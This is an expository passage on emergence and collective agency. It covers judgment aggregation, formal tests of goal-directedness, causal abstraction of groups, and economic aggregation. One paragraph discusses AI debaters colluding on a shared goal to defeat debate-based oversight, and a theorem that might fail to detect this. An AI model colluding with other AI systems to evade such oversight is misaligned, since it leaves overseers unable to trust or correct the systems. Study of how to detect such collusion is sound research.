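E_nl is the influence of a possibly different set of parts, {aₖ}, which can be far away. The factor σᵢ is a *filter function* that depends on the state of the whole system. Wherever it is zero, the rule reduces to the old two-term rule.

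A soldier might serve at a quiet border post in one of the two allied countries. On an ordinary day, his habits and the people at the post explain what he does, and a researcher who studied only quiet posts would conclude that nothing else matters. Then a third country invades the ally, two thousand kilometres away. The filter function is no longer zero, and the soldier packs for the front because of events among people he has never met. The researcher's theory was accurate under the conditions she studied but incomplete.

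People behave like the soldier every day, and Carroll and Parola point out that electrons could in principle do so too. Physicists usually test their theories on a few particles at a time, so they might have missed an extra term that switches on only inside brains. Carroll and Parola see no reason to believe in such a term and think that what we know of quantum field theory counts heavily against it.

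To an observer who thinks in terms of treaties, the treaty will seem to have moved the soldier. Philosophers call the influence of a whole on its parts *downward causation*, and Carroll and Parola call this appearance of it counterfeit. Whether the treaty is in force is a fact about people's states, and those states determine what the soldier does through orders passed from person to person. A complete micro theory, with the third term included, would predict his packing without reference to a treaty.

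The influence would be genuine in *augmented emergence*, or Type-3. Here the micro state fixes some of the macro theory's variables, but others don't depend on it at all. Carroll and Parola put these independent variables into the third term, again with a filter function that removes their effect when only a few parts interact. Φ is then no longer a map, because one micro state can go with several macro states. For example, two companies could match in every employee, contract and crate of stock while only one wanted the hospital market, and their employees would act differently as a result.

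Type-3 corresponds to what philosophers call strong emergence, which they take seriously mostly in connection with consciousness. The usual objection is that a micro theory makes predictions about any collection of its parts, however large, so if those predictions are wrong, the theory is false. Carroll and Parola avoid this by giving each theory its own domain, so that the micro theory is right about a few parts and doesn't apply to large collections. This makes the idea coherent but gives no reason to believe it. They say it might be more natural where the parts are themselves complex, as cells and people are. Even there, evidence would be hard to find. If two seemingly identical companies acted differently, a difference nobody had noticed, such as an email, would be a better explanation than a goal that doesn't depend on the people in the company.

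### Needing every member, then forgetting them

We need many members' states to determine the value of a nonlocal variable, but the prediction test requires us to predict without those states. These requirements are compatible because they apply at different times. For example, election officials have to count ballots from every district to find out who won. Once they have the result, they can destroy the ballots without making it harder to predict who will move into the presidential palace.

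For the three-member group, the table shows how often a forecaster will correctly predict the next majority if she knows only what the first column lists and has no record of the past.

| What the forecaster knows | Majority rule | Leader rule |
|---|---|---|
| Member 1's view | 0.887 | 0.972 |
| Member 2's view | 0.887 | 0.802 |
| The views of members 1 and 2 | 0.887 | 0.972 |
| The current majority | 0.972 | 0.887 |
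| All three views | 0.972 | 0.972 |

Under the majority rule, member 1 still agrees with the current majority 91 percent of the time, so the forecaster succeeds with probability 0.887 if she bets on his view. Asking member 2 as well doesn't improve her chances. If the two agree, they are the majority, and she would have bet on their view anyway. If they disagree, member 3 decides, and he is equally likely to be on either side. She has to hear from all three to reach 0.972, but once she knows the majority view, she doesn't need to remember which member holds which view.

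Under the leader rule, the figures for member 1 and the majority are swapped. The predictive variable is then a property of one member, and a head-count is an indirect and less reliable way to find out what he thinks.

In a larger group, the gap between one member and the whole can be much wider. Suppose 101 people each independently adopt the current majority's view with probability 0.6. The majority view still persists with probability of about 0.98, because more than half the members rarely depart from it at once. A single member's view predicts the next majority with probability of about 0.6, only slightly better than chance.

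A forecaster can safely discard everything in a count of the members except the result, but she has to count them again at some point if she wants to keep predicting well. In the three-member group, the current majority predicts the majority twelve steps later with a probability of about 0.75, and after a hundred steps it is practically useless.

Being spread over many members does not by itself make a variable predictive, as the example of "whether all three agree" showed. A goal is a nonlocal real pattern only if it passes the prediction test and also predicts better than information about a few well-chosen members would.

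### Three judges and a contract

Most members hold the majority view on any single question, but organisations often have to settle several connected questions, and then a group can arrive at a view that hardly any member shares. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, take an example from the legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager. Three judges must decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. He is legally liable if and only if there was a valid contract and he broke it.

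| | Valid contract? | Breach? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 2 | No | Yes | No |
| Judge 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Every judge reasons correctly, but the majority's answers contradict one another. The defendant is found not liable if the court votes directly on liability, but liable if it votes on the two premises and draws the conclusion that follows. Pettit calls the general problem the *discursive dilemma*. A group can follow the majority of its members on every question and risk contradicting itself, or it can stay consistent by overruling the majority on some question.

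In List and Pettit's other example, three workers who own their company consider giving up a pay rise to fund a guard against electrocution. Each thinks the sacrifice makes sense only if the danger is serious, the guard effective and the loss bearable. Each rejects a different one of these premises, so all three oppose the sacrifice. But each premise has two votes out of three, so if the workers vote on the premises, their company will adopt a measure that none of them supports.

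List and Pettit prove that the problem isn't limited to majority voting. No procedure can guarantee complete and consistent group judgments that include everything they entail if it accepts every rational combination of members' views, treats all members alike and treats all propositions alike. The judges' table illustrates the idea of the proof. Exactly two judges accept each of "there was a contract", "there was a breach" and "there were not both". A procedure that treats all judges alike and all statements alike must therefore accept all three statements or reject all three. If it accepts them, the court contradicts itself. If it rejects them, the court must hold that there were both a contract and a breach, while refusing to hold that there was a contract. A similar arrangement works for any larger odd number of members, and a tied vote is enough for even numbers. Mongin's *Judgment Aggregation*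 (2018) describes this theorem as the first of a long list.

Where a group's view is located depends on how the group escapes the dilemma. Under the leader rule, the group hands every decision to one member, so its judgments are as consistent as hers and a forecaster only needs to ask her. Majority voting also gives consistent judgments if an odd number of members can line up so that, on every question, supporters are on one side and opponents on the other. The majority's views are then exactly those of the member in the middle, although identifying that member requires knowing everyone's views. A group can also insist on unanimity, but it will leave many questions undecided and may get nothing done. If the workers vote on the premises and derive the conclusion, they can adopt a sacrifice that none of them wants.

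Suppose the court votes on the premises and so finds the defendant liable. Judge 2 then changes his mind and decides that there was no breach. He already thought the defendant was not liable, and the other judges' views stay the same. But two judges now deny the breach, so the court changes its view and finds the defendant not liable, even though no judge has changed their view on liability.

In *Group agency and supervenience* (List and Pettit, 2006), they draw the general conclusion. A rational group's judgment on a proposition depends on its members' judgments across many propositions, taken together, and not in general on what they think about that proposition alone. Someone who asked the judges only about liability could not have foreseen the change. Someone who knew how each judge would vote on both premises, and how the court combines votes, could have worked out either verdict with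 certainty. (*How to Be a Redundant Realist*, a 2012 reply to List and Pettit, disputes their further step from this kind of dependence to the claim that facts about members can't predict facts about the group.)

Such conflicts need not be common. If each judge were equally likely to hold any of the four combinations of views on the two premises, voting on the premises and voting on the conclusion would give different verdicts in 6 of the 64 possible cases. The dependence becomes nonlocal when an organisation gives each premise to different people, whereas three judges who deliberate in one room are near one another. At the kitchen-scale company, the safety officers might judge whether a press is dangerous, the engineers whether a guard would work, and the finance department whether the company can afford one. The company buys the guard if all three departments answer yes, and perhaps nobody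 in the building has considered the whole question.

List and Pettit's theorem concerns how a group's view depends on its members at one moment. The prediction test concerns what happens next, which can be easier to forecast when a group tries to be consistent. Pettit (2003), in *Groups with Minds of Their Own*, argues that any group that avows purposes will meet the dilemma and must impose reason on itself as a group. List and Pettit give the example of a political party that promises lower taxes in January and more defence spending in June, then must decide in September whether to cut spending elsewhere. If the party takes its record seriously, its two announcements may predict the decision better than a poll of its members on spending cuts, but they won't if it ignores the record and votes afresh on each question.

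### Aggregate, common and corporate attitudes

List's *Three kinds of collective attitudes* distinguishes three things people might mean when they say "the group wants" about an electorate, a crowd or a company, though they use the phrase as if it meant the same thing each time.

An *aggregate* attitude is a summary of the members' attitudes, such as the majority opinion in a poll. It depends on the rule for summarising, so there is no fact about what an electorate prefers independent of how preferences are counted. Market prices can also be summaries of this kind. In the Iowa Presidential Election Market, people trade bets that pay one dollar if a certain candidate wins. A risk-neutral trader who gives the candidate a 60 percent chance will pay up to 60 cents, so the price roughly measures the traders' collective confidence. Aggregate attitudes can be nonlocal, since the traders may be scattered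 across a country and deal with one another only through the price. But an aggregate attitude need not influence what the group does. List notes that an observer can ascribe one to people who share only a year of birth.

An attitude is *common* when every member holds it, believes the others hold it, believes the others believe the others hold it, and so on. Paper money keeps its value because of attitudes like this. A forecaster would need to know every member's states to establish that an attitude is common, but once she knows that it is, she can learn its content from any one member. Common attitudes are therefore widespread but not nonlocal in the sense relevant here.

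List also describes a false version, in which everyone wrongly believes that the others hold the attitude. Students drink heavily at parties because each thinks that the others are more comfortable with it than he is. A population can cooperate with a regime that every citizen hates. Such a group behaves as if it wanted something that its members don't want. But each member's mistaken belief about the others explains this behavior, and one frank conversation might reveal the mistake.

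A *corporate* attitude belongs to the group as an agent. List defines it by its function, so a company's desires are whichever of its states guide its actions the way a person's desires guide hers. He requires the group to be at least modestly rational, so a stampede has no corporate attitudes, even if it all moves in one direction. Corporate attitudes can depend on members' interconnected judgments about many things, and on contributions that aren't attitudes, which makes them the best candidates for nonlocal goals. But some corporate attitudes are local. List mentions that a state can act on beliefs that its intelligence services formed and most citizens have never considered. A few hundred people in one agency might then have all the information a forecaster needs.

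If the kitchen-scale company's wish for the hospital market is an attitude at all, it is a corporate one. It is neither aggregate nor common, because no manager set out to enter that market. It is also unusual for a corporate attitude, because List says that organisations typically form their beliefs and desires through procedures such as boards and committees, and no board ever adopted this goal. His definition still allows it, provided that some state of the company guides its bids and prices as a desire would. The analyst's correct forecasts are some evidence of such a state, but she has only watched the company from outside, where a state that guides its decisions can look just like one that merely accompanies them.

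## From predictable behaviour to a goal: interventions and causal abstraction

Forecasters can predict a hurricane's path days ahead from its position and the large-scale winds around it, without tracking individual air molecules. The path therefore passes the prediction test, at least approximately, but a hurricane doesn't want to go anywhere. Storms gain strength over warm water. To test whether a storm that stays over warm water is seeking it, we can ask what would happen if the warm water lay further west and the winds stayed the same. The storm would still go where the winds pushed it.

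The kitchen-scale company's goal needs the same kind of check. Suppose the government abolishes hospital tenders and hospitals start buying from a national catalogue. If the company only has a habit of answering tenders, its hospital sales will end. If it wants the hospital market, it will apply for a place in the catalogue. The analyst can't tell which will happen from years of correct forecasts about tenders, because the habit and the goal lead to the same bids as long as there are tenders.

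*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) turns this check into a definition. It proposes that an agent is a system that would adapt its way of acting if its actions influenced the world differently. A firm that sets prices to maximise profit would set different ones if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe stops the water, but it isn't an agent under this definition because its size wouldn't change if the pipe were wider.

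In the simplest case, a mouse stands on the middle of three squares, and the cheese is on the right nine times out of ten. The floor is icy, so the mouse goes the way it intended three times out of four and slips the other way the rest of the time. Heading right gets it the cheese 70 percent of the time, and heading left 30 percent. If the ice got so bad that the mouse usually slipped, it would do better to head left. If someone then moved the cheese so that it was usually on the left, the mouse would do better to head right again. A mouse that switches in both cases, once it has had a chance to learn about the change, is acting for the sake of the cheese. We can also test whether the mouse values position for its own sake. It would stop adjusting to the ice if getting the cheese no longer depended on where it stood, so position is only a means to the cheese.

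Whether something counts as an agent can depend on how much we include in the system. If someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat will keep switching it on in the cold. The thermostat's designers would have built it differently had they known about the rewiring, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with the process that created it as an agent, but not the thermostat alone. They treat most programs trained by reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error to earn a reward) the same way. Training in a different environment would have produced different behaviour, but the finished program no longer changes.

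Bacteria may be a natural example. Horibe and Suzuki (2025), in *Agency at the Interface*, distinguish systems that merely form patterns from systems that maintain themselves through their own regulation. They describe how *E. coli* turns down its respiration genes when the temperature rises, in anticipation of low oxygen. If warmth stops being a sign of low oxygen, the lineage can evolve to weaken this response, even if no single bacterium adapts.

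A company is even harder to separate from the process that creates it, because its staff rewrite its routines while it runs. Suppose the sales team ignores the hospital catalogue, but managers who join a year later apply for it. Whether the company adapted depends on whether we count hiring as something the company does.

### Scoring single systems

Applying Kenton and colleagues' definition requires experiments, or at least thought experiments. Earlier, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, tried to recognise agents just by watching them. They compare two explanations of a system's behaviour. The system might be a *device*, which reacts to its inputs in a way that one can describe directly, or an agent, which mostly does whatever best achieves some goal. They calculate how probable the observed behaviour is under each explanation, then use Bayes' rule, starting from even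 odds, to get the probability that the system is an agent.

A falling stone could be described as an agent that wants to reach the ground, but this doesn't explain why its path is a parabola, and Newton's laws predict the path directly. A thermostat is a borderline case, because the rule "heat when it is cold" and the goal "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple. The goal is clearly the better description of the network that picks moves in AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, because "it wants to win at Go" is far shorter than a list of the network's numerical settings.

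Orseau and colleagues tested the method on a marker that moved around a grid with four balloons in it. When the marker went in circles for 25 steps, the device explanation was hundreds of millions of times as probable as the agent explanation. When it went straight to a balloon, the agent explanation was about 900 times as probable as the device explanation. Even a 66-step route to a balloon that the marker could have reached in 36 strongly favoured the agent explanation, because that balloon was hard to reach.

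Kenton and colleagues raise two objections. If a system makes only one yes-or-no choice, the description of its behaviour is already as short as it can be, so citing a goal can't shorten it. The method is also based only on what a system actually does, so using it might lead us to say that the rock wants to block the pipe.

Kenton and colleagues' own method gives a yes or a no. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, replace this with a score. They pick a goal and work out how a system would behave if it pursued that goal with a certain level of competence and were otherwise as random as possible. They then choose the level of competence that best fits the behaviour and compare its predictions with blind guessing:

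G = E[ln p(move | goal)] − ln(1/n)

Here n is the number of possible moves and E is the average over the system's actual behaviour. Suppose a mouse sees cheese to its left or right and goes towards it 80 percent of the time. The best-fitting model gives its moves an average log-probability of −0.50, and a coin toss gives −0.69, so the score is 0.19. A mouse that always went to the cheese would get the maximum of 0.69. (In bits, the two scores are 0.28 and 1.) A mouse that always went the other way would also get 0.69, because the measure tracks how unlikely the result is to be an accident. A system scores zero for any goal it can't affect.

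Achieving an easy goal is weaker evidence of having a goal than achieving a hard one. In a small grid world with a cliff and gusts of wind, the best route to a single goal square scored 37.8. When MacDermott and colleagues enlarged the goal area, the best route's score for reaching it fell to between 17 and 21, because many other routes would also have succeeded. When a neural network searched instead for the goal that best fitted the same route, the score stayed at 32 or more. The route led to the nearest goal squares, so it looked like pursuit of a narrower goal.

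A search for a system's goals has to limit which goals it considers. If a goal can refer to the system's own actions, any system that never acts at random will get the top score for the goal of doing exactly what it does. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by letting the user state goals in terms of outcomes alone. They also warn that a score holds only for circumstances like those observed, and suggest that interventions might separate true goals from ones that merely fit the observed behaviour.

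None of this work settles when several agents together count as one agent. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) adopts Kenton and colleagues' definition of agency to discuss systems of people and AI agents, but that definition applies to a single system and doesn't show how to derive a group's agency from its members.

### Mechanisms and best responses

In *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) define a group as a collective agent if we can predict its behaviour by treating its joint actions as rational and directed at a goal. Their definition ignores what the members think of one another, although many philosophers of collective action consider that essential.

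They start from a causal model, which lists variables and how each depends on its direct causes. To each variable they add a *mechanism variable*, which records the rule for that dependence. For example, the square where the mouse ends up is an ordinary variable, and the slipperiness of the ice is its mechanism. The mechanism behind a decision is the decision-maker's policy, the rule that turns what she knows into what she does. A change in one mechanism can change another, as when the mouse changes its policy because someone has moved the cheese.

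The hurricane lacks a rule of response that can change. The winds are an input that alters its path, but physics fixes how it responds to them, whatever else changes.

A *utility function* U gives a number to every way that the ordinary variables could turn out. Let c be the context, meaning the mechanisms of everything except the decision-maker. A policy s is a *best response* to c if no other policy would give a higher expected utility:

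s ∈ argmax over s′ of E[U | s′, c]

Under Jørgensen and colleagues' main definition, a decision-maker is an agent with utility U if its policy is a best response in every context the model allows, including contexts that never arise. The kitchen-scale company's record of bids therefore covers only one of the contexts that matter. The hospital catalogue would be another.

Now suppose that U is 5 whatever happens. All policies then do equally well, so each is a best response, and the rock in the pipe maximises U. Jørgensen and colleagues point out that this description makes no false predictions only because it predicts nothing of substance. They therefore call an agent *non-trivial* only if it responds differently to the same inputs in at least two contexts. The rock and the hurricane fail this condition.

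The condition excludes things that never adapt, but it doesn't exclude constant utility functions. A committee that rewrites its rules whenever a rival redesigns its logo behaves differently in different contexts. If its utility function is constant, all its rules are best responses, so it counts as a non-trivial agent even though it has no preferences. A utility function is informative about a group only if it rules out most of the policies the group could have adopted. Jørgensen and colleagues also acknowledge that anything can be an agent if any utility function is allowed. The analyst therefore has to choose the utility function before she sees the results, for the same reason that she must not adjust her coarse-graining map to fit events.

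### Putting one agent in place of several

Jørgensen and colleagues connect members to groups using *causal abstraction*, a relation between two causal models in which the simpler one correctly predicts the effects of interventions on the detailed one. One model describes the members, and the other represents the group as a single decision-maker. Each variable in the group model corresponds to its own set of variables in the members' model. A translation τ turns the values of the members' variables into values of the group's variables, much as Φ does. Another translation, ω, turns interventions on the members' mechanisms into interventions on the group's. For example, ω might turn "these forty engineers get a subsidised canteen" into "the company's wage costs fall by one percent".

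The group model is a *mechanized abstraction* of the members' model if, for every intervention y that ω covers,

P[τ(V)] after y = P*[V*] after ω(y)

where V stands for the members' variables and V* for the group's. As with Carroll and Parola's commuting condition, two routes have to end in the same place. On the long route, we intervene on the members, let them adjust to one another and summarise the result. On the short route, we translate the intervention and work out how a single agent would respond. Leaving everyone alone counts as an intervention too, so the models also have to agree about the undisturbed group. The abstraction is *strong* if someone could bring about every intervention in the group model by doing something to the members.

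If the members could settle on more than one outcome, the group model must allow exactly those outcomes. Even people who want the same thing can fail this requirement. Suppose two people share a payoff of 2 if both choose A, 1 if both choose B, and 0 if they choose differently. If each responds best to the other, they may settle on A or get stuck on B, where neither gains by switching alone. A single agent in charge of both choices would always pick A, so the two are not a collective agent under best-response rationality. Jørgensen and colleagues show that they become one if each correctly assumes, when choosing, that the other will adapt to her choice.

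### The actor and the critic

Members can also form a collective agent with a goal that none of them has. Many reinforcement-learning programs consist of an *actor*, which chooses actions, and a *critic*, which estimates how much reward each action will bring. In the simplest version (which Jørgensen and colleagues take from Kenton and colleagues), the two have separate utilities. The critic's utility is −(R − Y)², where R is the actual reward and Y is the reward it predicted for the chosen action, so it does best by predicting accurately. The actor's utility is Y. Neither is maximising R, because the critic does just as well by correctly predicting failure as success, and the actor will follow the critic's estimates even if they are badly wrong.

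Suppose the actor can go left or right and ends up in a red or a blue state. Going left leads to blue with probability 0.2, and going right with probability 0.8. Blue gives a reward with probability 0.9, and red with probability 0.1. An accurate critic estimates the value of going left at 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26 and the value of going right at 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74, so the actor goes right. If we swap the rewards, so that red gives a reward more often, the critic's estimates swap too and the actor goes left. A single agent that maximised reward would have done the same. But if we freeze the critic's estimates before swapping the rewards, the actor keeps going right. The pair adapts to where the reward is because the critic updates its estimates and the actor acts on them.

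Jørgensen and colleagues prove that this holds for any probabilities. A model with one agent, whose utility is the reward, is a strong mechanized abstraction of the model with two. Kenton and colleagues had already suggested the one-agent description in response to an objection from Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher. Christiano pointed out that a seemingly reasonable diagram, in which only the critic is an agent, implies that the system has no incentive to influence the state it ends up in. This is wrong, because the system steers towards whichever state gives more reward. The abstraction explains why the one-agent description is correct on this point.

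The proof assumes that the critic's estimates are always as good as they could be, which is not true of real programs while they are learning. The group model also leaves out the critic. If someone tampers with the critic, ω does not translate that change into the group model, so the group model makes no prediction.

A firm could work in much the same way. Its forecasters might earn bonuses only for accuracy, while its managers earn theirs for choosing the project with the highest forecast profit. The firm would then maximise expected profit, although nobody in it was trying to.

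### When the members never adapt

Jørgensen and colleagues also prove a theorem that can rule out a group goal, their Proposition 16. Suppose that a group model is a strong mechanized abstraction of a members' model, and consider one of the group's decisions. The decision-maker in the group model is not a non-trivial agent if two conditions hold:

- The summary of the inputs to the decision loses nothing, so inputs that differ for the members still differ in the group model.
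- Every member behind the decision has a fixed policy, which stays the same however the other mechanisms change.

Because the abstraction is strong, interventions on the members' surroundings could produce any context in the group model. The members' policies are fixed, so they respond to any given inputs in the same way in every context. Because the summary keeps all inputs distinct, the group's response to given inputs is also the same in every context. The group therefore never adapts, so it isn't a non-trivial agent. The actor-critic pair is not a counterexample, because the actor's policy changes with the critic's.

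The first condition often fails because a group-level description is supposed to drop detail. Suppose the kitchen-scale company's dispatch clerks always send urgent orders by courier and routine orders by post. In winter nearly all orders are urgent, and in summer nearly all are routine. If the group model records only that an order came in, the company seems to change its policy with the seasons, using couriers when its customers are in a hurry, as if it wanted to please them. But the clerks follow the same rule all year, and the apparent change of policy disappears once the model distinguishes urgent orders from routine ones. Proposition 16 doesn't apply to the model without that distinction, so it can't rule out that the company is a non-trivial agent, but that isn't evidence that it is one. A different intervention would also cast doubt on the goal. If roadworks made couriers slower than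 the post, the clerks would still use couriers for urgent orders.

Dropping detail about the inputs is sometimes harmless, so the first condition is stronger than the argument needs. In the three-member group, each member has a fixed policy, and the majority merges 000 with 100. Under the majority rule, the members respond to both in the same way, so the group can't appear to adapt. Under the leader rule, they respond differently, so someone who can see only the majority might switch member 1's view and conclude that the group had reversed its policy. It is enough if the group responds with the same probabilities to all the inputs that the summary merges, which is essentially the condition for lumping the states of a Markov chain.

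Jørgensen and colleagues suggest using results like this one to check on AI systems that debate each other in front of a judge. This oversight method could fail if the debaters pursued a shared goal instead of opposing each other. But a language model with frozen weights has a fixed policy in the theorem's sense, even though its responses depend on what it reads. If the group model included every word the debaters read, the theorem would seem to rule out a collective goal even if they were colluding. MacDermott and colleagues make a related objection that Kenton and colleagues' method can find or miss an agent depending on which variables the modeller labels as mechanisms.

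### Five countries and a thousand voters

An exact abstraction is too much to hope for in most groups, so Jørgensen and colleagues also ask how nearly a group behaves like one agent. They simulate five countries, which have between 99 and 412 citizens and 1,000 in total. Each country votes on how much to pollute. If q is a country's own pollution and Q is the total for all five, a citizen's utility is

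U = aq − bq² − dQ²

The first two terms represent the benefits of pollution, which shrink and eventually reverse as pollution increases. The third represents the harm everyone suffers from the world's total pollution. The numbers a, b and d differ from citizen to citizen. An intervention lowers a for individual citizens, as a tax or an advocacy campaign might. The countries then settle into a *Nash equilibrium*, in which no country can do better by changing only its own choice.

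The group model replaces each country's citizens with a single agent whose utility has the same form, with its own numbers A, B and D. In equilibrium, a country that acts on such a utility pollutes

q = α/2 − δQ

where α = A/B and δ = D/B. So α measures how much the country likes pollution, and δ how strongly it holds back when the world's total is high.

Jørgensen and colleagues compare three ways of voting. Under the *Vickrey–Clarke–Groves* mechanism (VCG), citizens report their utilities, and payments between them give them a reason to be honest. The country chooses the pollution level that maximises the sum of its citizens' utilities. In *median voting*, it adopts the middle one of its citizens' preferred levels, so half want more and half want less. In the *random dictator* system, it picks a citizen at random and adopts the level that citizen prefers.

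They first estimate δ for VCG and median voting by intervening only on the citizens of other countries and measuring how a country's own pollution changes with the total. For random dictators, they instead average the citizens' own ratios of d to b. They then train a neural network on 1,000 random interventions to serve as ω, translating interventions on citizens into a value of α for each country. The table shows the error summed over the five countries and averaged over 500 new interventions. The baseline predicts that pollution will equal its level before the intervention or, for random dictators, its average over many draws. For scale, total pollution would be about 8.3 if every citizen's a, b and d were in the middle of their ranges.

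| | VCG | Median voting | Random dictator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline error | 1.254 | 1.248 | 4.645 |
| Error when countries are agents | 0.062 | 0.142 | 5.077 |
| Difference from baseline | 95% lower | 89% lower | 9% higher |

The VCG result is a check on the method. A sum of utilities of this form has the same form, so under VCG each country is exactly the kind of agent the group model describes. The error of 0.062 therefore comes from imperfect training. Median voting is more informative, because the middle citizen's choice need not look like the choice of any single agent with a stable utility. Its error is more than twice VCG's but still far below the baseline's.

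In any single draw, a country with a random dictator is an agent, because the dictator has a utility of the right form and pursues it rationally. The group model fails because the network can't determine who won the lottery, and neither could any other predictor with the same information. As under the leader rule, we can predict the country by finding out what one person wants.

### How much of the work does the map do?

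The successes are also harder to interpret than they look. The network takes the intervention on each of the 1,000 citizens as an input, so it drops none of the detail about what happened to them. And the group-level goal hardly restricts what the network can predict. We can rearrange the equation for a country's pollution as

α = 2(q + δQ)

Any five pollution levels can therefore be made the rational outcome by choosing five suitable values of α, whatever the values of δ. A network could learn to predict pollution directly from the interventions on citizens, compute the values of α that correspond to its predictions, and pass them to the group model, which would turn them back into the same predictions. With a flexible enough network, this would work for any voting rule whose results depend on the interventions in a regular way, whether or not the countries behaved like agents.

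The network is fixed after training and predicts the results of interventions it has never seen, so using it is different from changing the coarse-graining map after the event. It remains unclear how much of its success is due to the idea that countries have goals. Comparing the network with the baseline can't settle this, because the baseline ignores the interventions altogether. A forecaster could beat the baseline without mentioning a country's goals, just by noticing that pollution falls when people come to like it less.

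A fairer comparison would be with a second network that is given the same interventions and predicts pollution directly, without using utilities. If it did equally well, the countries' goals would not make the forecasts more accurate, though they might still make them easier to understand.

We could also restrict the map. Under VCG, a country's α depends only on the total of the interventions on its own citizens:

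α = (Σa − Σλ) / Σb

where λ is the amount by which an intervention lowers a citizen's a. Five totals would therefore replace 1,000 separate numbers, and the group model would have to work out for itself how a change in one country affects the others. In the simulation, the network could use information about every country's citizens when it set the α of any one of them. If median voting still did well with only five totals, that would be much better evidence that its countries act like agents.

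Jørgensen and colleagues offer the simulation as a proof of concept and say that they put simplicity before realism. They also mention that such models could be used to ask how country A would react if country B adopted some policy, which would depend much more on the goals themselves. Suppose a treaty fixed B's pollution at zero. A network that had learned only how pollution responds to changes in citizens' preferences could not reliably predict what A would do. With the countries' utilities, we can predict A's response by setting B's pollution to zero and solving the remaining four equations. The simulation did not test any interventions of this kind.

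## Where group-level goals predict and where they fail: households, markets, ants and flocks

The five countries and their voters were simulated, but economists have long modeled real groups as a single imaginary decision-maker, because one shopper's behavior is easier to predict than that of a million. Biologists do something similar when they say that an ant colony prefers one nest to another. Researchers in both fields have tested how accurate such descriptions are.

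### When total income is enough

Suppose a forecaster wants to predict a town's food spending from its total income alone, while prices stay the same. Anna's food spending changes by 50p for every £1 change in her income, and Ben's changes by 20p. If £100 moves from Ben to Anna, she spends £50 more on food and he spends £20 less, so the town's food spending rises by £30 even though its total income hasn't changed. The forecast is therefore less accurate if it ignores how income is distributed.

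In the 1950s, the economist Terence Gorman worked out when she can. Each person's demand for each good must rise in a straight line with income, and the line must have the same slope for everyone:

xᵢ = aᵢ(p) + b(p) × mᵢ

Here xᵢ is the amount person i buys, mᵢ is that person's income and p stands for the prices. Summing over everyone gives a total demand that depends only on prices and on total income M:

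X = Σaᵢ(p) + b(p) × M

Tastes can still differ, because aᵢ can differ between people. Anna might buy far more food than Ben at every income. But everyone must divide an extra pound among the goods in the same way. If they do, the town buys what a single rational consumer with its total income would buy. The reasoning is the same as for lumping the states of a Markov chain, because every distribution of the same total income must lead to the same total purchases.

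Real towns don't meet this condition, since poorer households tend to spend more of an extra pound on food than richer ones do. Total income can still predict food spending very well. Suppose Anna earns £400 and spends half of any extra income on food, while Ben earns £600 and spends a fifth. If both incomes rise by the same percentage each year, together they spend 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.32 of every increase on food. A forecaster who has learned this figure will be right every year until the government taxes Ben to pay Anna. She will then predict no change, because total income hasn't changed, but food spending will rise by £30 for every £100 transferred. She could fix her theory by keeping two totals, one for people who spend like Anna and one for people who spend like Ben.

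### Consistent shoppers in an inconsistent market

When prices change, a group's combined choices can be inconsistent even if each member chooses consistently and nobody's income changes. Carla and Dev each have £12 a week for hot drinks. Carla buys six coffees first and spends what is left on tea. Dev buys six teas first and spends what is left on coffee.

| | Tea £1, coffee £2 | Tea £2, coffee £1 |
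|---|---|---|
| Carla | 0 teas, 6 coffees | 3 teas, 6 coffees |
| Dev | 6 teas, 3 coffees | 6 teas, 0 coffees |
| Together | 6 teas, 9 coffees | 9 teas, 6 coffees |

Neither of them does anything odd, but together they buy more tea when tea is expensive. If a single shopper with £24 made the same purchases, no stable goal would fit both choices. At the first set of prices, she could have bought the second basket for £21, so she must prefer the first. At the second set of prices, she could have bought the first basket for £21, so she must prefer the second.

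In the early 1970s, Hugo Sonnenschein, Rolf Mantel and Gérard Debreu proved how general this problem is. In their setting, people bring goods to a market and trade them at the going prices. The market's *excess demand* for a good is the amount people want minus the amount they brought. If everyone is rational and has well-behaved preferences, excess demand changes continuously with prices, it depends only on relative prices, and its total value across all goods is zero, because everyone spends exactly what their goods are worth.

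The Sonnenschein–Mantel–Debreu theorem shows that consumers' rationality guarantees essentially nothing else about excess demand. For any pattern of excess demand with those properties, leaving aside prices very close to zero, we can invent a set of rational consumers, no more numerous than the goods, who would produce exactly that pattern. So each trader having coherent goals gives us no reason to think that the market does. Real markets may still respond to prices in an orderly way, since the invented consumers may have tastes and possessions that no real population has. We need data to tell whether a particular market behaves like one consumer.

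Conversely, a crowd of people who choose at random can look quite sensible, as the economist Gary Becker pointed out in 1962. Suppose 10,000 shoppers have £12 each, and each picks at random from all the ways of dividing the money between tea and coffee. On average, half the money goes on each drink, so the crowd buys about six teas per person when tea costs £1 and three when it costs £2. At any prices and income, a single shopper who maximised ln(tea) + ln(coffee) would buy the same amounts as the crowd's average. The crowd therefore passes a test that Carla and Dev fail, although its members have no preferences.

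Describing the crowd as having a goal predicts well, but so does "half the money goes on tea", which is shorter and mentions no goal. Here, the goal adds nothing to a simple baseline.

### Who gets the child benefit

Couples seem more likely than markets to have group-level goals, because partners talk to each other. Economists traditionally treated a family as if it maximised a single utility function, either because its members agree or because one of them decides. Both versions imply *income pooling*, meaning that what the family buys depends on its total income and not on which member receives it.

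Comparing families in which the wife earns more with families in which she earns less is a poor test of whether couples pool their income. A woman who earns more may work longer hours and need clothes for the office, so her spending could differ even if the couple pooled everything. In the late 1970s, the United Kingdom changed its support for families with children and moved a substantial allowance from husbands to wives. This provided a better test because the couples' own choices did not cause the change.

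Economists used the Family Expenditure Survey to track spending on clothing, which, unlike food or heating, usually has an obvious owner. Spending on women's and children's clothing rose relative to men's at about the time of the change. A couple that acted as one agent would have had no reason to shift its spending, because its members could have passed the money between them.

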